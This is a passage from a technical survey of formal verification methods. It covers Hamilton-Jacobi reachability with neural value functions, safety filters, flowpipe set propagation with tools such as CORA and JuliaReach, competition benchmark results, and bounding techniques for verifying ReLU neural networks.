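In practice, the equation alone may not guide training well enough. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) reviews several remedies from 2025. Sharpless and co-authors add training examples from simplified linear games and report results for systems with tens of state variables. Feng and co-authors take examples from model predictive control, as do Teoh and co-authors in a method called MADR. Training also needs $H$ at every sampled point, but for some systems no formula gives the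 best inputs, so other researchers approximate or bound $H$.

A small residual doesn't prove that the estimate is right. In the example with $|d| \le 1.5$, suppose a network has learned $|x| - 1 - 0.4\tau$ instead of $|x| - 1 - 0.5\tau$. Its residual is only 0.1, but the error adds up over time. With 10 time units left, the network puts the edge of the unsafe set at 5 instead of 6, so it labels a state at 5.5 safe even though the disturbance can force a collision from there. The average residual also hides local errors, since a badly wrong value in one state out of 100,000 hardly changes it.

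*Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) studies when DeepReach's estimates converge uniformly to the true solution. This supports the method in principle, but a theorem about a limit doesn't give the error of a particular trained network.

### Checking a learned value function

A statistical check takes little computation. It draws random states that the network labels safe, simulates each with the network's controller, and counts the collisions. If 10,000 independent samples produce none, we can be 99.9 percent confident that fewer than about 0.07 percent of such states would fail the same test. This is useful for comparing networks, but it doesn't show whether any particular state is safe. The figure also depends on the sampling method and the simulated disturbance. If that disturbance follows the network's own gradient and the gradient is wrong,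 the test may be too easy.

A formal check can use the sign of the residual. Suppose $\rho \le 0$ at every state and time, and the controller always picks the input that attains the maximum in $H$. As the clock runs, the remaining time $\tau$ falls, so the estimate changes along the trajectory at the rate

$$-\frac{\partial V_\theta}{\partial \tau} + \nabla V_\theta \cdot f \ \ \ge\ \ -\frac{\partial V_\theta}{\partial \tau} + H \ \ \ge\ 0.$$

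An estimate that starts positive therefore stays positive, and since $l \ge V_\theta$, the system never enters the unsafe set. The argument doesn't require an accurate network. The function $|x| - 1 - 0.6\tau$ passes the check and encloses the true unsafe set, while $|x| - 1 - 0.4\tau$ fails it, although their residuals are about equally large.

*ConDR* (2026) makes this criticism of DeepReach, whose training penalises positive and negative residuals equally and can therefore label unsafe states as safe. ConDR instead aims for a *subsolution*, a function whose residual is never positive. Training can enforce this only at the sampled points, so proving it everywhere requires a program that bounds the network's output and gradient over whole regions of states. The number of regions may grow exponentially with the dimension, a problem the network was supposed to avoid.

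### A fixed controller that sees the wrong state

The game so far assumes that the controller knows the true state. Finding the best controller without this knowledge is much harder, as it is in discrete time. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, avoid this by fixing the controller $\pi$ and asking only whether it is safe. If it receives $x + e$ instead of $x$, with a bounded error $e$, the system becomes

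$$\dot x = f\big(x,\ \pi(x+e),\ d\big).$$

Only the disturbance and the error remain free, so $H$ is a minimum over these two. Lin and colleagues compute $H$ exactly for simple controllers. For a neural network, they bound the outputs it could give for errors of the permitted size, then take the worst control within those bounds. The bounds may include controls that the network cannot produce, which makes the result more conservative.

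Lin and colleagues first tested an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. A network estimates its position and heading from the images of a wing-mounted camera. They measured the network's errors on simulated images, chose error bounds that cover a given share of them, and solved the equation for the next 20 seconds. The aircraft's starting state is safe as long as the bounds cover no more than 99.68 percent of the observed errors. At 99.7 percent, the original controller fails, but other settings of its two gains pass.

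The 99.68 percent is the share of single images whose errors stay within the bounds, not the probability that a run is safe. The proof assumes that *every* error during the run stays within the bounds. If a run uses 200 images and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds the bounds is about 47 percent. The theorem does not cover such runs, though most would probably still be safe, since one large error is much milder than the worst case in the proof.

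The second test was a rover that navigates around obstacles at night. With its headlights off, its position error can grow by 0.1 metres per second in each direction and its heading error by 0.02 radians per second. Lin and colleagues compared an expert controller with a neural network that imitates it. The network's unsafe set was larger, partly because it imitates the expert imperfectly and partly because the bounds on its outputs are loose. For the expert controller, they also ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from each grid state. The simulated estimate stabilized after a tenth of the runs but missed many unsafe states. They then used the unsafe sets to calculate how long the rover can drive safely before it must turn on its headlights.

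Lin and colleagues also compared their method with NNV 2.0, a tool that encloses the reachable states of neural-network control systems in simple geometric sets. For a rover with one obstacle, NNV's unsafe set was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while their method took under half a minute on a graphics processor. NNV replaces the set with a box at each step, and the extra volume accumulates. A more precise setting reduced the ratio for a one-second horizon from 2.4 to 2.0 but required too much computation for longer horizons.

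The comparison favours the grid in two ways. The rover has only three state variables, few enough for a grid to work well. NNV is also designed to enclose the true set, while a grid solution may include too much or too little unless someone also bounds its numerical error. Some of NNV's extra volume therefore comes from providing a stronger guarantee.

### Safety filters

The value function can also supervise another controller while the system runs. Lygeros, Tomlin and Sastry (1999), in *Controllers for reachability specifications for hybrid systems*, look for the *least restrictive* controller, which permits every input that keeps the system safe, like the sets of permitted controls in the discrete recursion. In the continuous case, any input is allowed inside the safe set. On its boundary, only inputs with

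$$\min_d \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d) \ge 0$$

are allowed, because they keep the system from crossing. A *safety filter* applies this rule to a controller that nobody has verified. It passes the controller's commands through as long as the state is well inside the safe set, and overrides them at the boundary.

Tomlin and colleagues work this out for two closely spaced groups of cars on an automated highway. The rear group can brake at 5 metres per second squared and the front group at 6. Cars within a group may bump into each other in an emergency, which can change a car's speed by up to 3 metres per second, but the groups must never collide. In the worst case, a bump speeds up the first car of the rear group, another slows down the last car of the front group, and then the front group brakes as hard as it can. If both groups drive at 30 metres per second, the gap must be at least

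$$\frac{33^2}{2 \cdot 5} - \frac{27^2}{2 \cdot 6} \approx 48 \text{ metres}.$$

A filter would make the rear group brake fully when the gap is down to 48 metres, and let it accelerate or brake freely when the gap is larger. Without the bumps, 15 metres would be enough. Tomlin and colleagues warn that such intuitive worst cases can be wrong. If the rules allowed gentle collisions between the groups, full braking might no longer be the best response.

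A real filter needs a margin because it checks the state only at intervals. In the example $\dot x = u + d$ with $|u| \le 1$ and $|d| \le 0.5$, the state can move 0.15 towards the unsafe set in 0.1 seconds, so a filter that checks every 0.1 seconds must step in at $|x| = 1.15$ rather than at $|x| = 1$.

A value function for the next 10 seconds guarantees safety only for those 10 seconds, during which the filter may steer the system into a state from which failure is unavoidable. To protect the system indefinitely, the filter needs the limit of $V$ as $\tau$ grows, because the controller can keep the system forever in the region where this limit is positive. For $|d| \le 0.5$ the limit is $|x| - 1$. For $|d| \le 1.5$ the unsafe set grows without bound, so no filter can keep the system safe forever from any starting state.

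## Enclosing the trajectories of nonlinear systems

Grids for the Hamilton-Jacobi equation soon become too large as variables are added. If the control law is already fixed, a program can avoid the grid by carrying sets forward from the initial set, as the 1995 procedure does. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) uses this approach, called *set propagation*, because the computation required by many set propagation techniques grows only polynomially with the number of variables.

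The 1995 procedure computes exact polyhedra only when variables change at constant rates. When trajectories curve, programs divide time into short steps and enclose the motion during each step in a simple set. The sequence of these sets, called a *flowpipe*, contains every trajectory, so if it does not intersect the unsafe set, the system is safe up to the last step.

### One step of a flowpipe

A point circles the origin at 1 radian per time unit, starting at (1, 0). In a time step of $\pi/4$ it moves along an arc to about (0.71, 0.71). The arc bulges outward from the straight line between its endpoints by up to $1 - \cos(\pi/8) \approx 0.076$, so a program has to widen the line by that amount to enclose the arc. Halving the time step reduces the amount to about 0.019.

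For a linear system $\dot x = Ax + w$ with $w$ in a bounded set $W$, the matrix $e^{A\tau}$ carries a state forward by one step $\tau$ if there is no disturbance. Althoff and colleagues describe a scheme whose first set $S_0$ is the convex hull of the initial set and its position after one step, enlarged to cover the bulge and the disturbance. Each later set follows from the one before:

$$S_k = e^{A\tau} S_{k-1} \oplus \tau W \oplus \beta B.$$

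The symbol $\oplus$ denotes the *Minkowski sum*, the set of all sums of a point from one set and a point from the other. $B$ is the unit ball, and $\beta$ bounds the remaining error, which shrinks with $\tau^2$.

A nonlinear system has no such matrix. We can use $\dot x = x^2$ with $x(0) = 1$ as a test case, because its exact solution is known. The solution is $1/(1-t)$, which reaches 1.1111 after a step of 0.1, and we can check a computed enclosure against this value.

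One approach simplifies the equation. Since $x^2 = 2x - 1 + (x-1)^2$, and the last term is between 0 and 0.04 as long as $x$ stays between 0.8 and 1.2, the state follows

$$\dot x = 2x - 1 + w, \qquad 0 \le w \le 0.04.$$

This is a linear system with a disturbance, and its solutions have $x$ between 1.1107 and 1.1151 after the step. The state stays between 0.8 and 1.2 throughout the step, so the bound on $w$ was justified. CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, uses this *conservative linearization* and chooses a new linearization point at each step. When the error becomes too large, it can also keep the quadratic terms.

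The other approach guesses a band around the trajectory and checks the guess. The true trajectory satisfies

$$x(t) = 1 + \int_0^t x(s)^2\, ds.$$

A band of functions contains the true solution if the integral takes every function in the band to a function in the band. Suppose first that $x(t)$ exceeds $1 + t$ by at most 0.01. The integral then gives an excess of up to 0.0124, which is outside the band, so this guess fails. With a band of 0.02, the integral gives an excess of at most 0.0146, which is inside the band. The solution after the step is therefore between 1.1103 and 1.1146.

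JuliaReach, a tool written in the Julia language, works this way with longer polynomials. It enlarges the band or shortens the step until the check succeeds, according to the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on a yearly competition between verification tools (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026). If the enclosure touches a guard, JuliaReach also computes which states can jump, then moves to the next step.

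### What each kind of set makes cheap

Computing a time step requires linear maps and sums of sets, and computing a jump requires intersections. No common kind of set makes all three fast to compute. The table shows how the number of operations grows with the dimension $n$, as Althoff and colleagues report for sets with about $n$ directions or generators.

| Set | Linear map | Sum | Intersection |
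|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Result isn't a box | $n$ | $n$ |
| Polyhedron, stored as inequalities | $n^3$ | $2^n$ | Join the two lists |
| Support function | $n^3$ | $n$ | No formula |
| Zonotope | $n^3$ | $n$ | Result isn't a zonotope |
| Taylor model | $n^3$ | $n$ | Result isn't a Taylor model |

Boxes lose precision whenever the motion mixes variables. They work best for *monotone* systems, in which raising a starting value or an input never lowers any later value. The trajectories from the lowest and highest corners then bound all the others.

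Polyhedra are ideal for guards, since intersecting two polyhedra only requires combining their lists of inequalities. But every step of the flowpipe computation includes a Minkowski sum, which can take exponential time.

**Support functions** give the extent of a set in any chosen direction, so summing two sets takes only one addition per direction. A program fixes a list of directions, called a *template*, and computes the extent of the flowpipe in each. SpaceEx, a tool for hybrid systems with linear dynamics, uses such templates, and the slides *Formal Verification with Reachability* (Frehse, Donzé and colleagues, 2020) present them. The method loses precision between the chosen directions. For example, a disc of area 3.14 becomes a square of area 4 with four directions and an octagon of area 3.31 with eight. This loss may not matter if the requirement concerns only a few directions. *Scalable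 Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) relies on this to avoid computing whole sets.

**Zonotopes**, CORA's main representation, consist of a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_1, \dots, g_p$ called *generators*:

$$Z = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^p \alpha_i g_i \ :\ -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1 \,\Big\}.$$

Multiplying a zonotope's centre and generators by a matrix gives its exact image under that linear map. Adding the centres of two zonotopes and joining their lists of generators gives their exact sum. But every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so cutting a square along its diagonal leaves two triangles that are not zonotopes.

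**Taylor models** consist of a polynomial $p$ over a domain, usually the initial states, and an interval $I$ that bounds the error. They can follow curved sets such as the arc $(a, a^2)$, and they keep track of how variables depend on each other. If two variables both equal $a$, with $a$ between −1 and 1, their difference is exactly 0, while boxes would only show that it lies between −2 and 2. Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, give the rule for products:

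$$(p_1, I_1) \times (p_2, I_2) = \big(p_1 p_2,\ \ \mathrm{Int}(p_1) I_2 + \mathrm{Int}(p_2) I_1 + I_1 I_2\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Int}(p)$ is an interval that contains all values of $p$. Squaring $a$ with an error of up to 0.1 therefore gives $a^2$ with an error of up to 0.21. Long formulas multiply the errors many times. Le and colleagues verify a controller that balances a pole on a cart by gradient descent, and one of its gradients has more than 31,000 nonlinear terms in the numerator alone. They use *shrink wrapping*, which absorbs the error interval into a slightly larger polynomial part.

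Flow\*, an older tool built on Taylor models, took part in the nonlinear competition category that Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2020) describe in *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report*. Neither Flow\* nor SpaceEx took part in the continuous and hybrid categories in 2026, though CORA and JuliaReach can still read model files in SpaceEx's format.

### The wrapping effect

Suppose a system turns every state by 45 degrees about the origin at each step, and the initial set is a square of side 1 centred there. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest box around it has side $\sqrt 2$. If the program keeps only this box, the next step turns the box and produces one of side 2. For a turn of $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees, the side grows from $s$ to

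$$s' = (\cos\theta + \sin\theta)\, s.$$

After eight steps every state is back where it started, but the box has side 16. This growth is called the *wrapping effect*. Smaller steps make it worse because the program draws a new box more often. Sixteen turns of 22.5 degrees give a side of 72, and as the turns get smaller the side approaches $e^{2\pi} \approx 535$.

A zonotope avoids the problem because it can represent the tilted square exactly. The first step turns the square's generators, (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), into (0.354, 0.354) and (−0.354, 0.354), and after eight steps the zonotope is the original square again.

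If a disturbance also moves the state by some amount within a square of side 0.1 at every step, each step adds two generators to the zonotope. A program that runs for thousands of steps has to replace many generators with a few larger ones. This encloses the set in a simpler shape, which causes wrapping again.

For linear systems, Althoff and colleagues describe a way around this that changes only the order of the calculation. The program keeps the initial set $Z$, the latest effect $V$ of a single push and the accumulated effect $Y$ of all pushes apart:

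$$Z_k = e^{A\tau} Z_{k-1}, \qquad V_k = e^{A\tau} V_{k-1}, \qquad Y_k = Y_{k-1} \oplus V_{k-1}, \qquad S_k = Z_k \oplus Y_k.$$

The matrix now acts only on $Z$ and $V$, which stay simple, and never on the growing set $Y$. In the example, the program can store $Y$ as a box. After eight steps the enclosing box has side 1.97, the smallest possible, whereas re-boxing the whole set at each step gives a box of side 19.6.

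This separation works only if the effects of the initial state and the disturbance add up, which they don't in nonlinear systems. Interval methods for nonlinear equations can use a remedy that Rudolf Lohner published in 1987, which stores a box in coordinates that turn with the motion, as Maïga (2013) explains in slides on hybrid reachability.

### Crossing a guard

In the thermostat example, the room starts cooling from somewhere between 20 and 22 degrees. It reaches 18 degrees after 1.05 hours if it starts at 20, and after 2.01 hours if it starts at 22. If each step lasts 0.1 hours, eleven sets of the flowpipe touch 18 degrees. Each gives a separate set of states in which the heater has just turned on, all at 18 degrees but at different times. If every crossing turned one set into eleven, three crossings would produce 1,331 sets.

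The program can merge the eleven sets into one, with a temperature of 18 degrees and a time between 1.05 and 2.01 hours. This loses no precision here, because the eleven sets fit together without gaps. In general, merging adds states that lie between the sets, as the convex hull did for the gas burner.

In a benchmark from the 2026 competition, a spacecraft approaches a station and may abort at any moment between 120 and 150 minutes. Ariadne, a tool based on rigorous numerical analysis, cannot merge sets, so it generated too many to finish. JuliaReach, which clusters them, verified the requirements in about a minute.

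The intersection may also have a shape that a zonotope cannot represent. CORA can use *constrained zonotopes*, which add linear equations between the coefficients $\alpha_i$. For a square with coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the equation $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = \alpha_3 - 1$, with $\alpha_3$ also between −1 and 1, leaves exactly the triangle on one side of the diagonal. CORA then encloses the result in a simpler shape before continuing, which loses some precision.

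A program can shrink the domain of a Taylor model to discard starting values that cannot reach a guard. For example, suppose a state starts at $a$, between −1 and 1, and moves at rate 1. It can reach a guard at 2 within 1.5 time units only if $a \ge 0.5$, so the program discards the smaller values. The remaining model still contains some states before the guard. According to Maïga, locating all crossings precisely with interval methods can take exponential time.

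Trajectories that only graze a guard are especially hard to handle. In a predator-prey benchmark, the guard is a circle that some trajectories touch and others narrowly miss, so the program has to follow runs with two crossings and runs with four. JuliaReach splits each of the initial set's two dimensions into five intervals, which gives 25 smaller sets. Smaller sets also reduce the error from nonlinearity, but the same split in seven dimensions would give 78,125 of them.

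These drawbacks are a reason to avoid guards where possible. Some methods divide the state space into fixed regions and use a different linear approximation in each, which adds a guard at every border. CORA avoids these guards by moving its linearization point instead. But guards can also help. For two coupled oscillators, CORA's developers added two artificial guards across the direction of motion, which shortened the set by bringing leading and lagging states together on a thin surface.

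These methods keep the 1995 loop of time steps and jumps, but they replace the exact time step with a flowpipe and the exact jump with an enclosure of the guard crossing. Every run still alternates between waiting and jumping, so the argument for safety only requires each computed set to contain the exact one. The loop ends differently, because most of these analyses stop at a fixed time and prove nothing beyond it.

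A program can sometimes still reach a fixpoint. Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026), in the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on linear dynamics, give an example with three vehicles that follow each other and repeatedly lose radio contact. The program CORA enlarges the reachable set at 50 seconds by 1 percent, continues from there, and checks that a later set lies inside the enlarged one. The sets already computed then cover all later behaviour, so the vehicles keep their distance forever. The calculation took 162 seconds.

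### What current tools can verify

The 2026 competition had seven nonlinear benchmarks. The tools' own developers choose the settings, an independent evaluation repeats the runs, and the organisers don't rank the tools. Geretti and colleagues report these times, in seconds, for the four tools that compute flowpipes:

| Benchmark | Variables | Ariadne | CORA | DynIbex | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
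| Car following a planned path | 10 | – | 152 | 573 | 32 |
| Chemical reaction, stiffest case | 3 | 594 | 310 | 6,432 | 217 |
| Coupled oscillators | 5 | – | 571 | 1,028 | 0.4 |
| Enzyme model, largest initial set | 7 | 299 | 248 | 1,820 | 0.9 |
| Predator and prey, with jumps | 2 | 81 | 9.6 | 21 | 1.6 |
| Spacecraft rendezvous, with jumps | 4 | – | 37 | 141 | 61 |
| Power grid after a fault | 15 | – | 299 | – | – |

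The running times are not always comparable, because the tools did not always prove the same thing. For the car, CORA allows disturbances that change at any moment, while JuliaReach treats them as unknown constants, so its guarantee is weaker. For the oscillators, CORA had to split the initial set into 13 parts. DynIbex, which combines interval methods with Runge-Kutta integration, needed 363 separate simulations and a partial worst-case analysis. In the power grid, 27 algebraic equations link the 15 variables to other quantities, and only CORA completed the analysis.

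The tools' precision varies as much as their speed. In the enzyme model, one variable starts in an interval of width 0.2, and its final enclosure has width 0.031 in JuliaReach and 2.07 in DynIbex. Both enclosures contain the true set, so that set is at most 0.031 wide and nearly all of DynIbex's width is over-approximation.

Settings also matter a great deal. For the stiffest chemical reaction, JuliaReach took 3,810 seconds in the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) and 217 seconds a year later, largely because its developers found better parameters and changed them partway through the run. A user without their experience might do much worse. The linear category tests how tools perform without such tuning by using random systems that the developers haven't seen. CORA solved one with 5,000 variables in 27 seconds without manual tuning, while JuliaReach had no result for systems with 500 or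 more.

Reachability tools can handle far larger linear systems than nonlinear ones. In Althoff, Carraro and colleagues' report, CORA bounded the temperature at the centre of a heated block with 125,000 variables in about 20 minutes, but neither CORA nor JuliaReach solved the version with a million. The block has no inputs or jumps, and the temperature only has to be bounded at one point. The largest linear benchmark with jumps, a vehicle powertrain with play between its gears, has 51 variables. JuliaReach took 0.009 seconds to analyse it and CORA took 227. JuliaReach analysed a brake with 1,001 jumps in 0.1 seconds, but a clock triggers those jumps, so their timing is known in advance. When the spacecraft could abort at any time in the first four hours, CORA needed 239 seconds and JuliaReach had no result.

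Two other tools in the nonlinear category don't compute flowpipes. PRoTECT searches for a *barrier certificate*, a function that is negative on the initial set, positive on the unsafe set, and never goes from negative to positive along a trajectory. It proved the enzyme model safe for unlimited time in 4.4 seconds, whereas the flowpipes covered 20 time units. PRoTECT cannot yet handle jumps.

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover. In the chemical reaction, the three concentrations change at the rates

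$$\dot x = -\alpha x + \beta yz, \qquad \dot y = \alpha x - \beta yz - \gamma y^2, \qquad \dot z = \gamma y^2,$$

and the benchmark asks for a tight bound on $x + y + z$. The three rates add up to zero, so the sum never changes. KeYmaera X proved this in 0.2 seconds for all values of the constants, while the flowpipe tools took minutes or hours to bound the same sum approximately. The enzyme model offers no such shortcut, and there KeYmaera X needed 23 million proof steps to cover the first 0.1 time units.

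## The set of outputs a neural network can produce

A flowpipe encloses the states that a differential equation can lead to. If a neural network computes the control, the program also has to enclose every control that the network might output along the way, so it needs a method for bounding a network's outputs over a set of inputs. Researchers also study this problem separately from control, because many networks, such as image classifiers, aren't used to control anything.

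For a network $N$ and a set $X$ of inputs, the possible outputs form the *image*

$$N(X) = \{\, N(x) : x \in X \,\}.$$

The network is safe on $X$ if this image does not intersect a given set of unsafe outputs. A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes each network as having five inputs, 300 ReLUs in six layers, and one score for each of five advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One requirement is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

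### Robustness as a one-move game

Most work on network verification concerns *local robustness*. An image classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. Suppose it correctly puts an image $x_0$ in class $c$, and an opponent may then change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. The network is robust at $x_0$ if

$$\forall \delta \text{ with } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon, \quad \forall j \ne c: \quad N_c(x_0 + \delta) > N_j(x_0 + \delta).$$

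In the game of Bertsekas and Rhodes, this problem is a single move by Nature. Nature picks $\delta$ from a known bounded set, the Controller has no reply, and the target set contains the outputs in which class $c$ has the highest score. Because the players don't alternate moves, no backward recursion is needed. The difficulty is instead that the disturbance passes through thousands of nonlinear units, whereas in the 1971 model it is added to the state.

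A proof of robustness covers one image and one set of changes to it. Other sets can be used if someone can describe them. In the MetaRoom benchmark, for example, the set is a box that contains the images a camera could record as it shifts by up to a hundredth of a millimetre or turns very slightly.

### Bounding a two-unit network

Take the network

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

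It computes the absolute value of $x$, so its true outputs run from 0 to 1.

The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, keeps a lower and an upper limit for each unit. Both units have outputs between 0 and 1, so the method gives $0 \le y \le 2$. An output of 2 would require both units to be at 1, but the first reaches 1 only at $x = 1$ and the second only at $x = -1$. The intervals don't record that both units depend on the same $x$. The method takes about twice as long as running the network, but in a deep network the overestimate grows from layer to layer, as it does when a program encloses a rotating set in a new box at each step.

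*Linear relaxation* keeps the dependence on $x$. If the input $z$ of a ReLU lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1

$$\alpha z \ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ \le\ \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

Here $l = -1$ and $u = 1$ for both units, so the upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$, which sum to 1. If both lower lines have the same slope, they sum to 0. This gives the exact range, $0 \le y \le 1$. But with slope 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second, the lower bound would be $y \ge x$, which only shows that $y \ge -1$.

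Zonotopes also give the exact answer. A zonotope method can enclose each ReLU between the parallel lines $z/2$ and $z/2 + 1/2$ and add a generator for the width of this band. The terms $x/2$ and $-x/2$ then cancel in the sum.

A unit is *stable* if its input cannot change sign. A stable unit either always passes its input through or always outputs zero, so a linear formula describes it exactly. If we split the inputs of the example at $x = 0$, both units are stable on each half, and even interval arithmetic gives the exact range from 0 to 1.

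The number of unstable units also depends on how the network is written. If $z$ lies between 1 and 3, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is stable, but $2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z-2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2-z)$ has the same value and contains two unstable units. The tool Relusplitter produces harder benchmarks by rewriting networks in a similar way, without changing the function they compute.

### On/off patterns and star sets

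For a fixed choice of which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network computes a single linear formula. Each on/off pattern therefore resembles a location in a hybrid automaton. The inequalities that an input must satisfy to produce the pattern act as a guard, and the formula takes the place of the location's law of motion. In the example, the first unit is on and the second is off when $x \ge 0$, which gives $y = x$, and the units swap when $x \le 0$, which gives $y = -x$.

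A calculation in a feedforward network passes through each unit only once, unlike a run of a hybrid automaton. The network has finitely many activation patterns, so a search through all of them always ends, and the undecidability results for hybrid automata don't apply.

The search may still take far too long, because $n$ units allow up to $2^n$ patterns. Many of these may be impossible, but the number of possible ones can also grow exponentially. The function $2|x| - 1$ folds the interval from −1 to 1 in half and stretches it back to its original length. A network that applies it 20 times in a row needs only 40 ReLUs but has over a million linear pieces.

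*Star sets* are a way to carry polyhedra through a network exactly. A star set has the form

$$\Big\{\, c + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i \ :\ C\alpha \le d \,\Big\}.$$

A star resembles a zonotope, but its coefficients $\alpha_i$ can be constrained by any list of linear inequalities. The linear part of a layer changes only the centre $c$ and the vectors $v_i$. At an unstable unit, the program splits the star in two, adding the inequality $z \ge 0$ to one part and $z \le 0$ to the other. In the second part, it also sets the unit's output to zero.

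In the example, the initial star is $x = \alpha$ with $-1 \le \alpha \le 1$. Splitting it gives one star with $y = \alpha$ and $0 \le \alpha \le 1$, and another with $y = -\alpha$ and $-1 \le \alpha \le 0$. Since $\alpha$ is still the input, the program can also work backward from an unsafe output to every input that causes one. If outputs above 0.9 are unsafe, those inputs are the ones above 0.9 and the ones below −0.9.

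Exact splitting can double the number of stars at each unstable unit. To avoid this, the program can keep a single star, add a coefficient for the unit's output, and bound it by the triangle that linear relaxation uses. NNV, a tool built on star sets, first searches for a counterexample by simulation. Next it tries a coarse enclosure, then a tighter one if that fails, and finally exact splitting.

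### Linear bounds with branch and bound

The tool α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain how the tool proves that $F(x) > 0$ for every $x$ in a box. When the property to prove is robustness, $F$ is the difference between the scores of two classes.

The underlying method, CROWN, starts from the output and works back to the inputs. It replaces each ReLU with its lower or upper line, depending on whether the unit enters the formula with a plus or a minus sign. This leads to a bound that is linear in the inputs, $F(x) \ge a^\top x + b$. The smallest value of the bound over the box $\ell_i \le x_i \le u_i$ is then

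$$\sum_{a_i > 0} a_i \ell_i + \sum_{a_i < 0} a_i u_i + b.$$

If this number is positive, the proof is complete.

The absolute-value network is too easy to show what happens when the number is negative. Consider instead

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1,$$

which peaks at 0.5. To prove that $y < 0.6$, let $F = 0.6 - y$. CROWN uses the upper line for the first unit and a lower line of slope $\alpha$ for the second:

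$$F \ \ge\ 0.6 - \frac{x+1}{2} + 2\alpha(x - 0.5) \ =\ 0.1 - \alpha + (2\alpha - 0.5)\,x.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the bound can be as low as −0.4. An extension called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, and the best slope here, $\alpha = 0.25$, raises this to −0.15. The bound is still negative, so it does not settle the question.

*Branch and bound* now splits the problem by whether the first unit is off or on:

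- If it is off, then $x \le 0$ and $F = 0.6 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$, which is at least 0.6.
- If it is on, then $x \ge 0$ and $F \ge 0.6 - x + 2\alpha(x - 0.5)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the right-hand side is 0.1 for every $x$.

Both bounds are positive, so $y$ always stays below 0.6. The second unit is still unstable for positive $x$, but the proof doesn't need to split it.

In this example, "the first unit is on" means $x \ge 0$, so the branch is a smaller box. In a larger network, the condition is an inequality $z \ge 0$ that involves many inputs. β-CROWN handles it by subtracting $\beta z$ from $F$ for some $\beta \ge 0$. This never increases the value where $z \ge 0$, so a lower bound on $F - \beta z$ is also a lower bound on $F$ in that branch. β-CROWN searches for the $\beta$ that gives the best bound, so it doesn't have to solve a linear program for every branch. According to Li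 and colleagues, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of branches at once.

Splitting the input ranges works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. For a small colour image with 3,072 inputs, halving each range once would produce $2^{3072}$ boxes. Tools therefore usually split units instead of input ranges when the inputs are images.

### Exact encodings and NP-completeness

A different approach hands an exact description of the network to a general-purpose solver. In *mixed-integer programming*, each unstable ReLU with input $z$ and output $t$ gets a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1:

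$$t \ge 0, \qquad t \ge z, \qquad t \le u a, \qquad t \le z - l(1 - a).$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $t = z$, and $a = 0$ forces $t = 0$. The solver can then find the exact minimum of $F$. It usually starts by letting $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the four inequalities describe the same triangle as linear relaxation. It then branches on $a$, so the two approaches have much in common.

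Solvers for *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) treat the on/off choices as a logic problem and use an arithmetic procedure to test whether a set of choices is possible. Guy Katz and colleagues adapted this idea to networks in 2017 with a solver called Reluplex. It extends the simplex algorithm for linear programming, lets some units violate the ReLU rule temporarily, and repairs them one by one. It splits a unit only when repairs don't resolve the violation. NeuralSAT, a newer tool, also records impossible combinations of choices. Once it finds that two units cannot both be on, for example, it skips every later branch that would turn on both.

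Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. The problem is to decide whether some input satisfies a given list of linear conditions on the inputs and outputs. It is in NP because a linear program can quickly check the answer once the right on/off pattern is given. It is as hard as any problem in NP because a network can encode *3-SAT*, the problem of whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can be true.

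One of the competition's benchmarks, SAT ReLU, consists of such encodings. To see how one can work, let each $x_i$ lie between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning "true". The clause "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$" becomes the unit

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3).$$

For inputs of 0 and 1, it outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Let $y_1$ be 1 minus the sum of these units over all clauses, and require $y_1 \ge 1$. To rule out values between 0 and 1, let $y_2$ be the sum over all variables of

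$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1),$$

which is the smaller of $x_i$ and $1 - x_i$, and require $y_2 \le 0$. An input that meets both requirements exists exactly when the formula can be true. With $v$ variables and $c$ clauses, the network has only $c + 2v$ hidden units.

So a fast algorithm for verifying all ReLU networks would also be a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, and few computer scientists expect one to exist. But this concerns only the worst case. In 2026, four tools solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances, which had up to 100 variables, in at most a couple of minutes each.

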